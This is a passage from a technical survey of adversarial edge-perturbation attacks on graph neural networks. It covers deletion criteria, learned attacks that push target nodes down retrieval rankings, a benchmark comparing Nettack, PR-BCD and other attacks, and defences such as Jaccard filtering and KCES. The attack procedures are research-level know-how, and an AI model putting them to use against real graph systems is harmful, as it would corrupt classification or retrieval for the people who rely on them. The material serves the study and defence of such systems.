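| Photos | −0.989 | 0.309 | 0.060 |
| Computers | −0.993 | 0.274 | 0.042 |
| DBLP | −0.989 | 0.289 | 0.056 |

Removing the most central edges changed the model least, so an attacker who targeted them as the most important would be choosing some of the least effective edges to delete.

Much of this pattern may come from degree. In a two-layer GCN, the score reduces to $w_1(i) + w_1(j)$, and $w_1$ tends to grow with a node's degree. Edges with low scores therefore mostly join low-degree nodes, and the GCN's scaling gives those edges the most weight. D'Angelo and colleagues don't compare WalkCentrality with degree alone, so we don't know how much the longer walks help.

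The word "redundancy" can also be misleading. In the eight-node graph, edge 1-5 has the highest score (2.47), although it is the only connection between the two halves. Edge 2-3 has the lowest (1.85), although nodes 2 and 3 are also connected through node 1. If each node's vector records its evidence for the two classes, deleting 1-5 moves the vectors at its ends by a total of 0.37, versus 0.16 for 2-3. This reverses the pattern in the table, because WalkCentrality ignores features and 1-5 happens to join two classes.

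Large changes to the embeddings of an edge's endpoints also need not produce errors. D'Angelo and colleagues found no detectable difference in test accuracy between using unlearning methods to remove the lowest-scoring edges and using them to remove the highest-scoring ones. Even retraining a GCN without half of the edges lowered accuracy by only 4.5 points on Computers, 2.9 on Photos and 0.2 on DBLP, because the node features in these graphs are informative enough to make up for most of the missing edges. WalkCentrality looks more promising for attacking one node's embedding than for reducing overall accuracy, but nobody appears to have tested it for either.

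### Earlier tests of simple deletion rules

Embedding methods that use only the edges cannot fall back on features. Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness*, tested ten such methods, including DeepWalk and node2vec, against 14 strategies for changing edges. Six strategies added edges, six deleted them and two did both. The deletion rules were:

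- random choice
- the highest sum of the two degrees
- the highest product of the two degrees
- two rules based on how much an edge contributes to degree assortativity
- random choice among edges within a class.

The best rule depended on the task. With 20% of the edges deleted, the strongest rule against node classification on Citeseer removed edges between high-degree and low-degree nodes. Mara and colleagues suggest that this leaves the embedding method with too little information about the low-degree node. For reconstructing the original edges of a Facebook graph and Polblogs, removing the edges with the highest degrees did the most damage. Knowing the class labels gave no significant advantage over the degree rules.

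For node classification, random additions did more damage than random deletions at budgets up to about 20% of the edges, and deletions did more damage at larger budgets. Performance collapsed completely only when 90% of the edges were gone.

Most of the deletion attacks were not allowed to disconnect the graph. Lifting this restriction reduced the average F1 score from 0.651 to 0.612 for random deletions and from 0.637 to 0.606 for deletions by degree. The 0.039 drop for random deletions was larger than the 0.014 drop from choosing edges by degree instead of at random with the restriction in place.

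Targeting nodes by betweenness has a similarly modest benefit. In *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks*, Goel, Moriano and colleagues (2025) deleted the edges of nodes chosen either at random or with a preference for high betweenness, in synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes. Their largest budget was 70%, far more than an attacker could use unnoticed. At that budget, a GAT's community recovery fell by 76% to 83% with random deletion and by 81% to 85% with targeted deletion. For GraphSAGE, a GNN that aggregates a sample of each node's neighbours, it fell by 70% to 79% with random deletion and by 73% to 80% with targeted deletion.

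### Pushing a node down a ranking

Two studies from 2026 apply deletion to node retrieval. A retrieval system turns a query into a vector $q$ and ranks all nodes by how similar their embeddings are to it, usually by cosine similarity. The attacker wants a target node $v$ to appear lower in the results, and may delete up to $B$ of its edges before the system computes the embeddings. If $r(v)$ is the target's position before the attack and $r'(v)$ its position afterwards, the demotion is

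$$\Delta r(v) = r'(v) - r(v)$$

A positive value means the attack worked. Both studies report the average rank demotion, the mean of $\Delta r$ over the targets.

Khosrojerdi, Hamidi Rad and Bagheri (2026), in *Adversarial Edge Perturbation Framework in Graph-based Retrieval*, train a small neural network to predict how much each deletion would demote the target. They describe an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ by

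$$h_e = \left[\,\mathrm{AGG}(z_i, z_j)\;\Vert\; d_i,\, d_j\,\right]$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the two embeddings, AGG is a function that combines them into one vector, and the bars mean that the two degrees are appended to the result. The network turns $h_e$ into a score $s_e$. For training, the attacker needs edges whose deletion has a known effect on the target's rank. Whenever edge $a$ causes a larger demotion than edge $b$ at the same target, the loss includes the term

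$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_a - s_b)}\right)$$

which is small only if the network scores $a$ well above $b$. The network therefore learns the order of a target's edges, which is all the attacker needs. To attack, it scores the target's edges and deletes the top $B$.

The table shows the percentage of targets that each method demoted. VIKING is an earlier gradient-based attack on embeddings.

| | GCN, Cora | GCN, CiteSeer | GCN, PubMed | GraphSAGE, Cora | GraphSAGE, CiteSeer | GraphSAGE, PubMed |
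|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 38 | 61 | 67 | 36 | 57 | 70 |
| PageRank | 38 | 58 | 71 | 36 | 52 | 73 |
| VIKING | 29 | 47 | 61 | 29 | 43 | 65 |
| Learned scorer | 60 | 81 | 79 | 53 | 85 | 81 |

The learned scorer beat the better of the two structural rules by 17 to 28 points on Cora and CiteSeer and by 8 points on PubMed. These differences are large, but the table has no row for random deletion. A deletion can move a node up, down or not at all, so without the random rate readers cannot tell whether 38% is better or worse than chance.

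A fall of one place counts as a success, so the size of the demotion matters too. On Cora, which has 2,708 nodes, the plotted averages are roughly three to five places for every method, including random deletion. On PubMed, which has 19,717, they are roughly 30 to 60 places. A larger graph probably has more nodes with almost the same similarity to the query, so a small drop in similarity moves a node below more of them. Average demotions on different graphs are therefore not comparable.

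Khosrojerdi and colleagues suggest that structural rules work better on denser graphs. Their figures don't support this, because CiteSeer has the fewest edges per node (2.7, compared with 3.9 on Cora) and both rules did much better there than on Cora.

The edge description also omits the query. A deletion might move the target away from one query and towards another, but the network gives the edge the same score for both, so it can learn only an average effect.

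### Does degree predict the rank change?

Khosrojerdi and colleagues justify the learned scorer with a theorem titled "Non-Correlation of Structural Metrics and Rank Change". It states that for a connected graph and a fixed target, no monotonic function $g$ of the two degrees satisfies

$$g(d_i, d_j) \propto \Delta r(v, e)$$

for all edges $e$. The proof uses the linear form of a GCN, where the effect of an edge depends on terms such as $(A^{k-1})_{vi}(XW)_j$. These contain walks of several steps and the features at the other end, while a degree counts only direct neighbours.

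The central idea is right, because the degrees of an edge's two endpoints are not enough to predict how deleting it will change a node's margin. In the eight-node graph, edges 1-2 and 5-6 both join a node of degree 4 to one of degree 2, but deleting 1-2 lowers node 1's margin from 0.799 to 0.656, while deleting 5-6 raises it to 0.827.

The title is much stronger than the theorem. Exact proportionality on every edge is a very demanding condition, and a score can fail it while still correlating strongly with the rank change. An attacker only needs a score that tends to put harmful edges near the top. Ranking node 1's edges by the neighbour's degree gives the correct order of harm, even though the same rule fails for node 5. The theorem as stated also can't hold for every connected graph, because if a graph has only one edge, any positive constant is proportional to a positive rank change.

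The argument doesn't extend to PageRank either. The theorem mentions only degrees, and the proof covers PageRank by treating it as a measure of direct connections. But a node's PageRank depends on its neighbours' scores, and through them on the whole graph. The baseline in the experiments uses personalised PageRank, in which the random walker always jumps back to the target. This score ignores node features, but it adds up walks of every length from the target, much like the powers of $A$ in the proof.

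Whether degree is useful is a question for experiments, and the other retrieval study answers it fairly clearly.

### Sampled neighbourhoods and ablation labels

Hosseini and colleagues start from the idea that the effect of an edge depends on what surrounds it. A retrieval system may also use only part of a node's neighbourhood at any one time. Their attack therefore scores each edge in several sampled neighbourhoods and averages the results:

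1. Measure the target's utility $J(G; v)$, its average similarity to the relevant queries.
2. Delete each of the target's edges in turn, measure the utility again and restore the edge.
3. Sample several neighbourhoods around the target. Each contains the target, its direct neighbours and a random selection of more distant nodes, up to a size limit.
4. Describe each edge as it appears in each neighbourhood, and train a network to predict the measured effect from the description.
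5. To attack, sample new neighbourhoods, average the network's predictions for each edge and delete the $B$ edges with the highest averages.

The measured effect is called an ablation label, since ablation means removing one part to see what changes:

$$\hat{S}(v,e) = \max\left(0,\; J(G;v) - J(G \setminus e;\, v)\right)$$

The paper's introduction describes these deletions as happening inside each sampled neighbourhood, but the method deletes edges from the full graph, and an edge has the same label in every neighbourhood. The network therefore never learns how an edge's effect changes with its surroundings. Averaging over samples may still make the predictions more stable, but the paper includes no comparison with a version that uses a single neighbourhood.

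The labels also assign zero to every deletion that helps the target or has no effect on it, so the network can't learn to tell these two kinds apart. This matters when the budget allows more deletions than there are edges whose removal would hurt the target.

The next table gives the average rank demotion after five edge deletions for two embedding models, EPAGCL and GCA, which learn without class labels. Negative numbers mean the targets rose in the ranking. "Degree" deletes the edges to the neighbours with the lowest degrees, and "link prediction" deletes the edges that a separate model predicts are least likely to exist.

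| | PubMed, EPAGCL | PubMed, GCA | Amazon-Photo, EPAGCL | Amazon-Photo, GCA | CoraFull, EPAGCL | CoraFull, GCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.7 | −14.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Degree | 27.6 | 25.0 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 10.9 | 13.2 |
| PageRank | 21.1 | 18.3 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 9.4 | 12.8 |
| Link prediction | 4.8 | −39.9 | −5.7 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| VIKING | 15.4 | −13.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
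| Nettack | 14.1 | −30.1 | 2.9 | −0.5 | 2.6 | 18.0 |
| Learned scorer | 76.8 | 81.1 | 15.3 | 12.8 | 17.0 | 28.3 |

The learned scorer did best in every column and at every smaller budget. The demotion it caused was about three times as large as the demotion from using degree on PubMed, and 1.6 to 2.1 times as large on the other two graphs.

Choosing edges by degree beat random deletion in all 30 combinations of graph, model and budget. With a single deletion on PubMed, it lowered EPAGCL's targets by an average of 14.6 places, compared with 2.8 for random choice. These results are hard to reconcile with a claim of no correlation, but they fit the GCN's degree scaling.

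### When deletion helps the target

Random deletions on PubMed moved GCA's targets up the ranking, by 2.6 places after one deletion and 14.4 after five. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to edges that carry noisy messages, and the same effect appears in the eight-node graph when node 1 loses its edge to node 5. Link prediction was even worse for the attacker and raised the targets by 39.9 places. An edge that looks unlikely often joins two dissimilar nodes, so deleting it tends to remove noise from the target's neighbourhood. The baselines did not include the opposite strategy, deleting the edges to the most similar neighbours, which needs no queries and would help test how much the learned scorer adds.

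Nettack also raised GCA's targets on PubMed, by 30.1 places. Degree beat it in five of the six columns, with CoraFull under GCA as the exception. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that Nettack's linear surrogate can't capture the complex interactions in modern GNNs. A simpler explanation is that Nettack has a different goal, which is to lower a classification margin. Its strongest changes are also usually additions, so if the experiment allowed only deletions, it ruled out most of them.

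Lowering a node's margin does not always lower its rank. Suppose a query asks for first-class nodes, and the system ranks the eight nodes by the cosine similarity between the query and their evidence for the two classes. Node 1 starts in fourth place, behind nodes 2, 3 and 4. Deleting its edges to those three nodes flips its predicted class, which counts as a complete success for Nettack. But node 1 stays in fourth place, because every second-class node and node 8 are still less similar to the query. Nettack's results here are therefore weak evidence about surrogate models in general.

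### The cost of measuring deletions

Both studies call their attacks black-box because the attacker never sees the model's parameters or gradients. In the terms used here, they need a fairly powerful query attacker. To get each training label, the attacker must have the system process a graph with an edge missing and return the target's new rank or similarity. Khosrojerdi and colleagues' attacker also reads the node embeddings. The degree rule needs only the edges, so part of the learned scorers' advantage comes from better information.

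An even simpler method for an attacker with this much access is to measure the utility before the attack and after deleting each edge on its own, delete the edge with the largest measured effect, and repeat the process on the altered graph. PubMed nodes have 4.5 edges on average, so the first round takes five or six queries for a typical target. Neither study includes this method as a baseline. A learned scorer is worth using only if it works on targets whose edges the attacker has not measured, or if measuring every edge of a target would take too many queries. It is therefore easier to justify on Amazon-Photo, which has 31 edges per node, than on PubMed.

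Short candidate lists also make the methods harder to compare at larger budgets. When a target has five edges or fewer, any method that uses its full budget of five deletes them all, so all such methods get the same result. The large differences on PubMed at that budget must therefore come from targets with more edges than the average node, or from methods that left part of the budget unused. Reporting the results separately for each target degree would show which explanation is right.

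## Measuring the damage and comparing criteria fairly

Reporting results by target degree would also help in tests on classifiers. Published attacks use different targets, victim models and budgets, so their success rates rarely show which criterion is better. Ngo and colleagues therefore ran six published attacks and a simple baseline of their own on six graphs under one set of rules. The published attacks were Nettack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA and GOttack, which all use a surrogate model. The study took 453,461 training runs, including 354,501 to tune the models.

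Ngo and colleagues found gaps in the original evaluation of each attack. The PGD evaluation covered only a GCN, the GOttack evaluation used a single data split, and the PR-BCD evaluation did not include Nettack or FGA, even on small graphs.

### The procedure

The benchmark tests each attack in six steps:

1. Split the nodes at random into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. Do this five times.
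2. For each split, train the victim on the clean graph with every combination of settings in a grid (2,187 combinations for a GCN), and keep the one with the best validation accuracy. Tune the attacker's surrogate on the clean graph too.
3. Train the chosen victim three times.
4. For each trained victim, pick 50 test nodes that it classifies correctly: the ten with the highest degree, the ten with the lowest degree, the ten with the highest margin, the ten with the lowest margin, and ten at random.
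5. Attack one target with a budget of one to five changes, and check the victim's prediction on the altered graph. This gives the evasion result.
6. Retrain the victim on the altered graph and check again, which gives the poisoning result. Then restore the graph and move to the next target.

Each misclassification rate is therefore an average over 750 attacks. The printed pseudocode reverses the success condition, so it counts the predictions that stay correct.

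With one change per target, Nettack's average rate over four kinds of victim rose from 26.1% in evasion to 34.8% in poisoning on CiteSeer, but fell slightly on PubMed, from 31.0% to 30.1%. Part of the rise on CiteSeer may come from retraining itself rather than the choice of edges. Retraining can flip a prediction near the decision boundary even if the graph stays the same, and because every target starts out correctly classified, any such flip counts in the attacker's favour. Random changes also became slightly more effective after retraining on Cora, where the GCN's rate rose from 13.2% to 15.3%. An evaluator can measure the effect of retraining alone by retraining the victim on the clean graph and counting the targets that flip.

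### How the choice of targets changes the results

Most earlier studies follow the original Nettack experiments, which used 40 targets: ten with the highest margins, ten with the lowest and 20 chosen at random. These targets include few high-degree nodes, because most nodes in a citation graph have only a few edges. The next table shows the percentage of Cora targets that a GCN misclassified after one change in an evasion attack. The figures for the usual targets were calculated by adding back the differences that Ngo and colleagues report.

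| Attack | Usual targets | Benchmark targets |
|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 43.0 | 32.1 |
| PGD | 41.0 | 29.3 |
| FGA | 39.8 | 27.9 |
| GOttack | 39.5 | 28.5 |
| Nettack | 36.8 | 29.6 |
| SGA | 36.3 | 26.3 |

Every attack's success rate is 7 to 12 percentage points higher on the usual targets than on the benchmark's. The ranking also changes, with Nettack moving from fifth place to second, although most of the gaps between attacks are small. Across all victims and budgets, the success rate was lower on the benchmark's targets by about 7 points on Cora and CiteSeer and 15 points on PubMed. The largest difference was on PubMed, where a PGD evasion attack with three changes flipped a GCN's predictions for 67.8% of the usual targets but only 40.9% of the benchmark's.

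High-degree targets account for the drop. In the poisoning tests, the attacks flipped only 5% to 28% of them, averaged over the undefended victims and the three citation graphs. Success also fell with degree when Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD were used for evasion attacks on Cora. On average, they flipped 88% of targets with one edge, 65% with four, 50% with eight and 6% with 14. The decline isn't smooth, since the rate is 31% at degree 10 but 47% at degree 12. Ngo and colleagues suggest that local structure and model bias explain these fluctuations. Chance is a simpler explanation, because few Cora nodes have that many edges and the standard deviation at degree 12 is 41 points.

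Results on the usual targets thus don't show how poorly attacks work on well-connected nodes. But the benchmark's targets are not representative either. The ten best-connected nodes and the ten with the lowest margins, whose predicted class almost any change might flip, each make up 0.4% of Cora but 20% of the targets. Neither the usual targets nor the benchmark's give the chance of success against a randomly chosen node. Results for each group of targets are more useful than one average, because readers can weight the groups to match the nodes they care about.

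### A simple baseline

Ngo and colleagues' own baseline, L1D-RND, uses degrees and features but needs no labels and no model. To attack a target, it works as follows:

1. Choose at random, with equal probability, whether to add or delete an edge.
2. For an addition, draw a random sample of the nodes that are not yet neighbours of the target, and connect the target to the one with the highest degree.
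3. For a deletion, draw a random sample of the target's original neighbours, and delete the edge to the one with the highest influence score.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The influence score of node $u$ is the L1 norm, or sum of absolute values, of the features of $u$ and its neighbours:

$$s(u) = \sum_{w \in \{u\} \cup \mathcal{N}(u)} \sum_k |X_{wk}|$$

where $\mathcal{N}(u)$ is the set of neighbours of $u$. On a citation graph, the score counts the words in a paper and in all its neighbours, so it grows with degree. Both rules therefore favour hubs, which is the opposite of what works best against a GCN.

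In the eight-node graph, when node 4 is the target and node 5 is in the sample, an addition connects the two and lowers node 4's margin from 0.671 to 0.271. This helps the attack only because node 5, the one hub not already connected to node 4, happens to belong to the other class. A deletion can only remove edge 4-1, which raises the margin to 1. When node 1 is the target, its neighbours' influence scores are 12 for node 5, 7 for nodes 2 and 3, and 5 for node 4. The baseline therefore deletes edge 1-5 whenever node 5 is in the sample, which raises node 1's margin from 0.799 to 1.149.

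### Results on the citation graphs

The table below gives the percentage of Cora targets that a GCN misclassified. "Random" adds or deletes an edge at the target without following either of the baseline's rules.

| Attack | Evasion, 1 change | Evasion, 2 changes | Poisoning, 1 change | Poisoning, 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.2 | 20.1 | 15.3 | 30.8 |
| L1D-RND | 13.2 | 22.5 | 15.5 | 34.7 |
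| SGA | 26.3 | 44.7 | 29.3 | 63.7 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 46.1 | 30.0 | 65.1 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 49.3 | 33.3 | 63.2 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 48.0 | 31.7 | 58.5 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 49.6 | 33.5 | 63.1 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 53.9 | 32.8 | 63.7 |

The baseline performs poorly here, although Ngo and colleagues call it "surprisingly good". With one change, it does exactly as much damage in evasion as random choice, and at every budget in the table it flips only about half as many targets as the published attacks. On undefended victims, it had the worst average rank of the seven methods over the three citation graphs.

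The differences among the six published attacks are much less certain. In evasion attacks with one change, PR-BCD leads Nettack by 2.5 points, but the standard deviation between runs is 3.5 points for PR-BCD and 5.2 for Nettack. PR-BCD also has an advantage because its surrogate and the victim are both GCNs. Across all four victim models, Nettack was the strongest attack in 36 of the 48 evasion comparisons with two to five changes.

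The baseline did come first in some single-change tests against PNA, a model that combines several ways of pooling neighbours' vectors. On CiteSeer it flipped 39.3% of PNA's targets, compared with 32.8% for Nettack and 32.3% for random choice, so the published criteria were also of little use in this test. The PubMed figures look unreliable because raising the budget from one change to two should not halve the damage, yet the baseline's rate fell from 39.3% to 18.3% and the rate for random choice fell from 33.7% to 13.5%. The standard deviation for one change was 26 points, which suggests that some of the trained PNA models were unstable and would have changed their predictions after almost any edit.

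Comparing the baseline with random choice at all five budgets shows more clearly what its two rules add. In evasion attacks on Cora, the rules raised the misclassification rate by an average of 2.5 points on the GCN, 3.0 on GraphSAGE, 5.0 on GIN and 9.5 on PNA. This order fits the expectation that hubs matter less to a model that scales them down, as the GCN does.

Ngo and colleagues attribute part of the effect to the "influence of hub-attachment", but their ablation gives little support for this. Against PNA, a version of the attack that only adds edges and one that only deletes them did about equally well. In the other half of the ablation, against the defended model GRAND, the reported means and standard deviations are identical for the two versions in all ten columns. Two different attacks would almost never produce identical figures, so one set is probably a copy of the other.

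### Tuned and untuned victims

Tuning the victim can change the results as much as choosing different targets. When Ngo and colleagues repeated the tests on victims with fixed settings, the rates differed by 5.2 points on average and by as much as 20.8. Tuning does not consistently help or hinder the attacker. It raised the share of targets flipped by SGA's poisoning attacks on GIN by about 15 points on Cora and CiteSeer, but most attacks on GraphSAGE for PubMed flipped fewer targets when the victim was tuned.

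The baseline, a nearly random rule, would have looked far better without tuning the GIN. With five changes in an evasion attack on Cora, the baseline flipped 60.0% of the targets on an untuned GIN, and Nettack flipped 63.6%. On the tuned GIN, the baseline flipped 43.7% and Nettack flipped 65.2%. An evaluator who used fixed settings could have concluded that the baseline was as good as Nettack.

Tuning also adds to the attacker's computing time, but published running times don't include it. The benchmark tries 243 combinations of settings for a GCN surrogate on each split. Training the chosen surrogate then takes about a second on Cora, and FGA takes less than a hundredth of a second to attack each target.

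### Heterophilous graphs

The attacks rank very differently on the heterophilous graphs. The table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified in evasion attacks.

| Attack | Squirrel, 1 change | Squirrel, 5 changes | Chameleon, 1 change | Chameleon, 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| GOttack | 13.3 | 13.6 | 23.5 | 22.8 |
| L1D-RND | 24.9 | 71.5 | 21.9 | 66.5 |
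| PGD | 47.7 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 59.5 |
| SGA | 52.0 | 66.8 | 45.5 | 55.3 |
| PR-BCD | 69.9 | 73.1 | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| FGA | 62.4 | 71.6 | 62.4 | 61.1 |

Ngo and colleagues' praise for the baseline is better founded on Squirrel and Chameleon. With five changes, the baseline is level with FGA on Squirrel and second only to PR-BCD on Chameleon. They give it an average rank of 2.33 on the two graphs, but the ranks in their detailed tables average about 3.1, which still puts it third, behind FGA and PR-BCD.

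Its results with one change are too unstable to interpret. On Squirrel the mean is 24.9% and the standard deviation is 33.1 points. If the random choice between adding and deleting were independent for each target, the averages over 50 targets would vary much less. It looks as if in some runs nearly every target gained an edge and about 70% flipped, while in others nearly every target lost an edge and hardly any flipped. The runs may have reused the same random numbers for each target.

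One edge can flip 60% to 70% of the targets on Squirrel, where the average node has more than 80 edges. This is also surprising, because the scaling in a standard GCN would give a new neighbour very little weight. However, the benchmark's grid also includes GCN victims that combine their neighbours by sum, mean or maximum. With a sum or a maximum, one hub could outweigh many ordinary neighbours, which would favour a rule that attaches targets to hubs. These settings might also explain Nettack's failure, since its surrogate gives hubs less weight.

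The benchmark compares L1D-RND with random choice only on the citation graphs. Its results on Squirrel and Chameleon therefore show that an attack that needs little computation can work on those graphs, but they don't show that L1D-RND works because of its degree and feature rules.

### A large graph

Most of the attacks take too much time or memory to run on OGB-ARXIV. FGA and PGD need the full adjacency matrix, which takes more than 100 GB. Nettack takes about 21 minutes to make a single change at one target and GOttack about 10, compared with 13 seconds for PR-BCD, half a second for SGA and 0.1 seconds for L1D-RND. The table gives the evasion misclassification rates (%) for the three attacks that finished.

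| Attack | GCN, 1 change | GCN, 5 changes | GraphSAGE, 1 change | GraphSAGE, 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 16.0 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 34.7 |
| PR-BCD | 23.3 | 39.3 | 20.7 | 28.0 |
| SGA | 36.7 | 58.7 | 40.7 | 71.3 |

The baseline, which attaches the target to a hub, comes close to PR-BCD on the GCN and beats it on GraphSAGE with two or more changes. PR-BCD is weak in this setting, where its random blocks cover only a small share of the possible pairs and its surrogate differs from the GraphSAGE victim. SGA, which searches near the target and uses labels to guide the search, beats the baseline by 18 to 43 points at every budget and takes only slightly more time. These figures come from one split and three runs, so they are less certain than those for the smaller graphs.

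### Criteria by attacker knowledge

The benchmark covers only two of the five levels of attacker knowledge in any depth. Six of its attacks are grey-box, and the baseline has access to structure and features. PR-BCD was originally a white-box attack, but in the tables above it uses a surrogate model, so its results don't measure the most damage a white-box attacker could do.

Results for the other levels have to come from different studies, and most of them can't be compared on one scale. Geisler and colleagues note that all nodes share one budget in a global attack. A global budget of 5% on Cora allows about one change for every ten nodes, and the attacker can ignore nodes that are hard to flip, unlike a targeted attacker with one change per target.

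The comparison below therefore uses four separate tests, each with its own victim, budget and measure of damage.

| Test | Source | Dataset | Budget | Measure of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ngo and colleagues | Cora | 1 change per target, evasion | targets misclassified by a GCN |
| B | Hussain and colleagues | Cora | 5% of edges, poisoning | accuracy left on a GCN (lower is stronger) |
| C | Hosseini and colleagues | PubMed | 5 deletions per target | places lost in a ranking by EPAGCL |
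| D | Fang and colleagues | Cora | as many changes as the target has edges, evasion | targets misclassified by a GCN |

Figures in the next table are comparable only if they have the same letter. Times are per target in tests A and D and for the whole attack in test B. They exclude tuning time.

| Attacker | Criterion | Operation | Test | Damage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure-only | random | add or delete | A | 13.2% | – |
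| Structure-only | random | add | B | 80.6% | – |
| Structure-only | low degree, distant communities (Structack) | add | B | 78.5% | 3 s |
| Structure-only | random | delete | C | 13.7 places | – |
| Structure-only | PageRank | delete | C | 21.1 places | – |
| Structure-only | lowest-degree neighbour | delete | C | 27.6 places | – |
| Structure-and-features | high degree, L1 score (L1D-RND) | add or delete | A | 13.2% | 0.003 s |
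| Structure-and-features | Jaccard or cosine similarity | add | none | no separate test | – |
| Grey-box | entropy distance and degree (NGA) | add | D | 74.7% | 0.004 s |
| Grey-box | margin (Nettack) | add or delete | D | 90.4% | 0.9 s |
| Grey-box | margin (Nettack) | add or delete | A | 29.6% | 0.4 s |
| Grey-box | gradient (FGA) | add or delete | A | 27.9% | 0.007 s |
| Grey-box | gradient on sampled pairs (PR-BCD) | add or delete | A | 32.1% | 3 s |
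| Grey-box | meta-gradient (Metattack) | add or delete | B | 76.8% | 8 min |
| Query | learned from measured deletions | delete | C | 76.8 places | – |
| White-box | gradient on the victim (PGD) | add or delete | B | 75.2% | 12 min |

Nettack flipped 29.6% of targets in test A and 90.4% in test D. The attack is nearly the same, but test D allows ten changes to a target with ten edges, while test A allows one change per target and makes a fifth of the targets hubs. Raising the fixed budget to four changes, about the average degree on Cora, doesn't close the gap, since Nettack still flipped only 62.1% of the benchmark's targets. Comparing a new criterion's result in one test with Nettack's in the other could therefore give an error of 60 points.

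Within each test, more information usually means more damage. In test A, the attacks that use labels and a surrogate flip at least twice as many targets as the two that don't. In test B, each step from random additions to Structack, Metattack and PGD lowers accuracy by another 1.6 to 2.1 points. In test C, choosing deletions by their measured effects does nearly three times as much damage as the best structural rule. Running time doesn't follow the same pattern. FGA is over 400 times faster than PR-BCD in test A and does nearly as much damage.

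The evidence is weakest for attackers who see features but no labels. L1D-RND represents this group poorly because it prefers hubs and uses features only for deletions. A better test would connect each target to low-degree nodes that share none of its words, under the same rules as the benchmark. This method would be about as fast as L1D-RND, and the evidence on degree and homophily suggests that it would do more damage to a GCN on a citation graph. Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein distance are not in the table because they remain untested as edge-ranking criteria.

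### A checklist for claims about criteria

A claim that one criterion beats another is convincing if the experiment meets these conditions:

1. Both attackers have the same budget in the same units. One change per target, the target's degree and 5% of all edges are three different budgets. If the attacker has to obtain accounts, the number of accounts should match too.
2. Both attackers have the same information. A criterion that needs labels should face another grey-box attack as well as a degree rule. Otherwise the test measures the value of the labels.
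3. Both attackers may make the same kinds of changes. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* does this for an attack that changes only features, by comparing it with a version of Nettack that also changes only features.
4. At least one comparison replaces the selection rule and nothing else. The same paper combines Nettack's rule for choosing nodes with a separate method for changing their features, which helps separate the effect of choosing better nodes from the effect of changing them more harmfully.
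5. The results include random choice with the same budget and the same permitted changes. Without it, the 13.2% for L1D-RND on Cora would look like an achievement of its degree and feature rules.
6. The evaluator tunes the victim and any surrogate on clean data, separately for each split, and uses the same tuned victims for every attack.
7. The results show low-degree and high-degree targets separately. A criterion that wins only on nodes with one or two edges may be useless against the accounts that matter most.
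8. The difference is large compared with the spread across splits and training runs. If the averages are close, the evaluator should compare the attacks target by target on the same trained victims, so that differences in how hard the targets are to flip cancel out.

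## How defences change which edges work

Even a comparison that meets all eight conditions ranks the criteria for only one victim model, and most victim models tested so far had no defence. Defenders use attackers' measures to find suspicious edges and remove or weaken them. The edges that a criterion ranks highest may therefore have little or no effect on a defended model.

### Filtering by similarity and by rank

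Jaccard-GCN deletes every edge between nodes whose features have a Jaccard similarity below a threshold, then trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph. Wu, Wang and colleagues proposed it after finding that attacks tend to connect nodes with few features in common.

GNNGuard makes a similar comparison inside the model. In every layer, it measures the cosine similarity between a node and each of its neighbours and gives dissimilar neighbours little or no weight.

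SVD-GCN doesn't look at features. It uses a singular value decomposition, which writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of separate patterns, and keeps only the $r$ strongest:

$$A \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the strength of pattern $k$, and $u_k$ and $v_k$ describe which nodes take part in it. The reasoning behind this defence is that Nettack's changes mostly affect the weak patterns. High-degree nodes dominate the strong patterns. If SVD-GCN kept only the strongest pattern of the eight-node graph, the entry for edge 1-5, which joins the two hubs, would fall from 1 to 0.69, and the entry for edge 1-4 would fall from 1 to 0.26.

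A filter can change which edge does the most harm. Suppose the defender of the eight-node graph deletes all edges between nodes that share no words. This removes edge 1-5 and any such edge the attacker adds. The table gives node 4's margin on the linear surrogate, with and without the filter.

| Added edge | Shared words | Margin, no filter | Margin, filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.671 | 0.844 |
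| 4-2 or 4-3 | one | 0.788 | 0.926 |
| 4-8 | one | 0.422 | 0.544 |
| 4-5 | none | 0.271 | 0.844 |
| 4-6 or 4-7 | none | 0.164 | 0.844 |

With the filter in place, node 8 goes from being a mediocre choice to the only new neighbour that lowers the margin, and the two choices that were previously best have no effect.

### Scoring edges by kernel complexity

A defender can also score edges by how they affect the whole graph. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, propose a method called KCES, which cleans the graph before training:

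1. Average each node's features with its neighbours' using the GCN's scaling, and rescale each result to length 1. Call the result for node $i$ $\tilde{x}_i$.
2. Cluster these vectors and use the clusters, coded as numbers in a vector $\hat{y}$, in place of labels.
3. Compute the complexity of the graph.
4. Remove each edge in turn, recompute the complexity and record the size of the change as the edge's score.
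5. Delete the edges with the highest scores.

The complexity depends on how similar the averaged vectors are:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\tilde{x}_i^{\top}\tilde{x}_j\left(\pi - \arccos(\tilde{x}_i^{\top}\tilde{x}_j)\right)}{2\pi}, \qquad \mathrm{GKC} = \frac{2\,\hat{y}^{\top}H^{-1}\hat{y}}{N}$$

GKC is high when nodes with similar vectors have different labels. For two nodes, each labelled 1 or −1, GKC is 4 if the cosine similarity of their vectors is 0. If the similarity is 0.9, GKC falls to 2.3 when the labels match and rises to 17.5 when they differ. Adding an edge makes the averaged vectors of its two nodes more similar, so an edge between clusters tends to raise GKC and one within a cluster tends to lower it.

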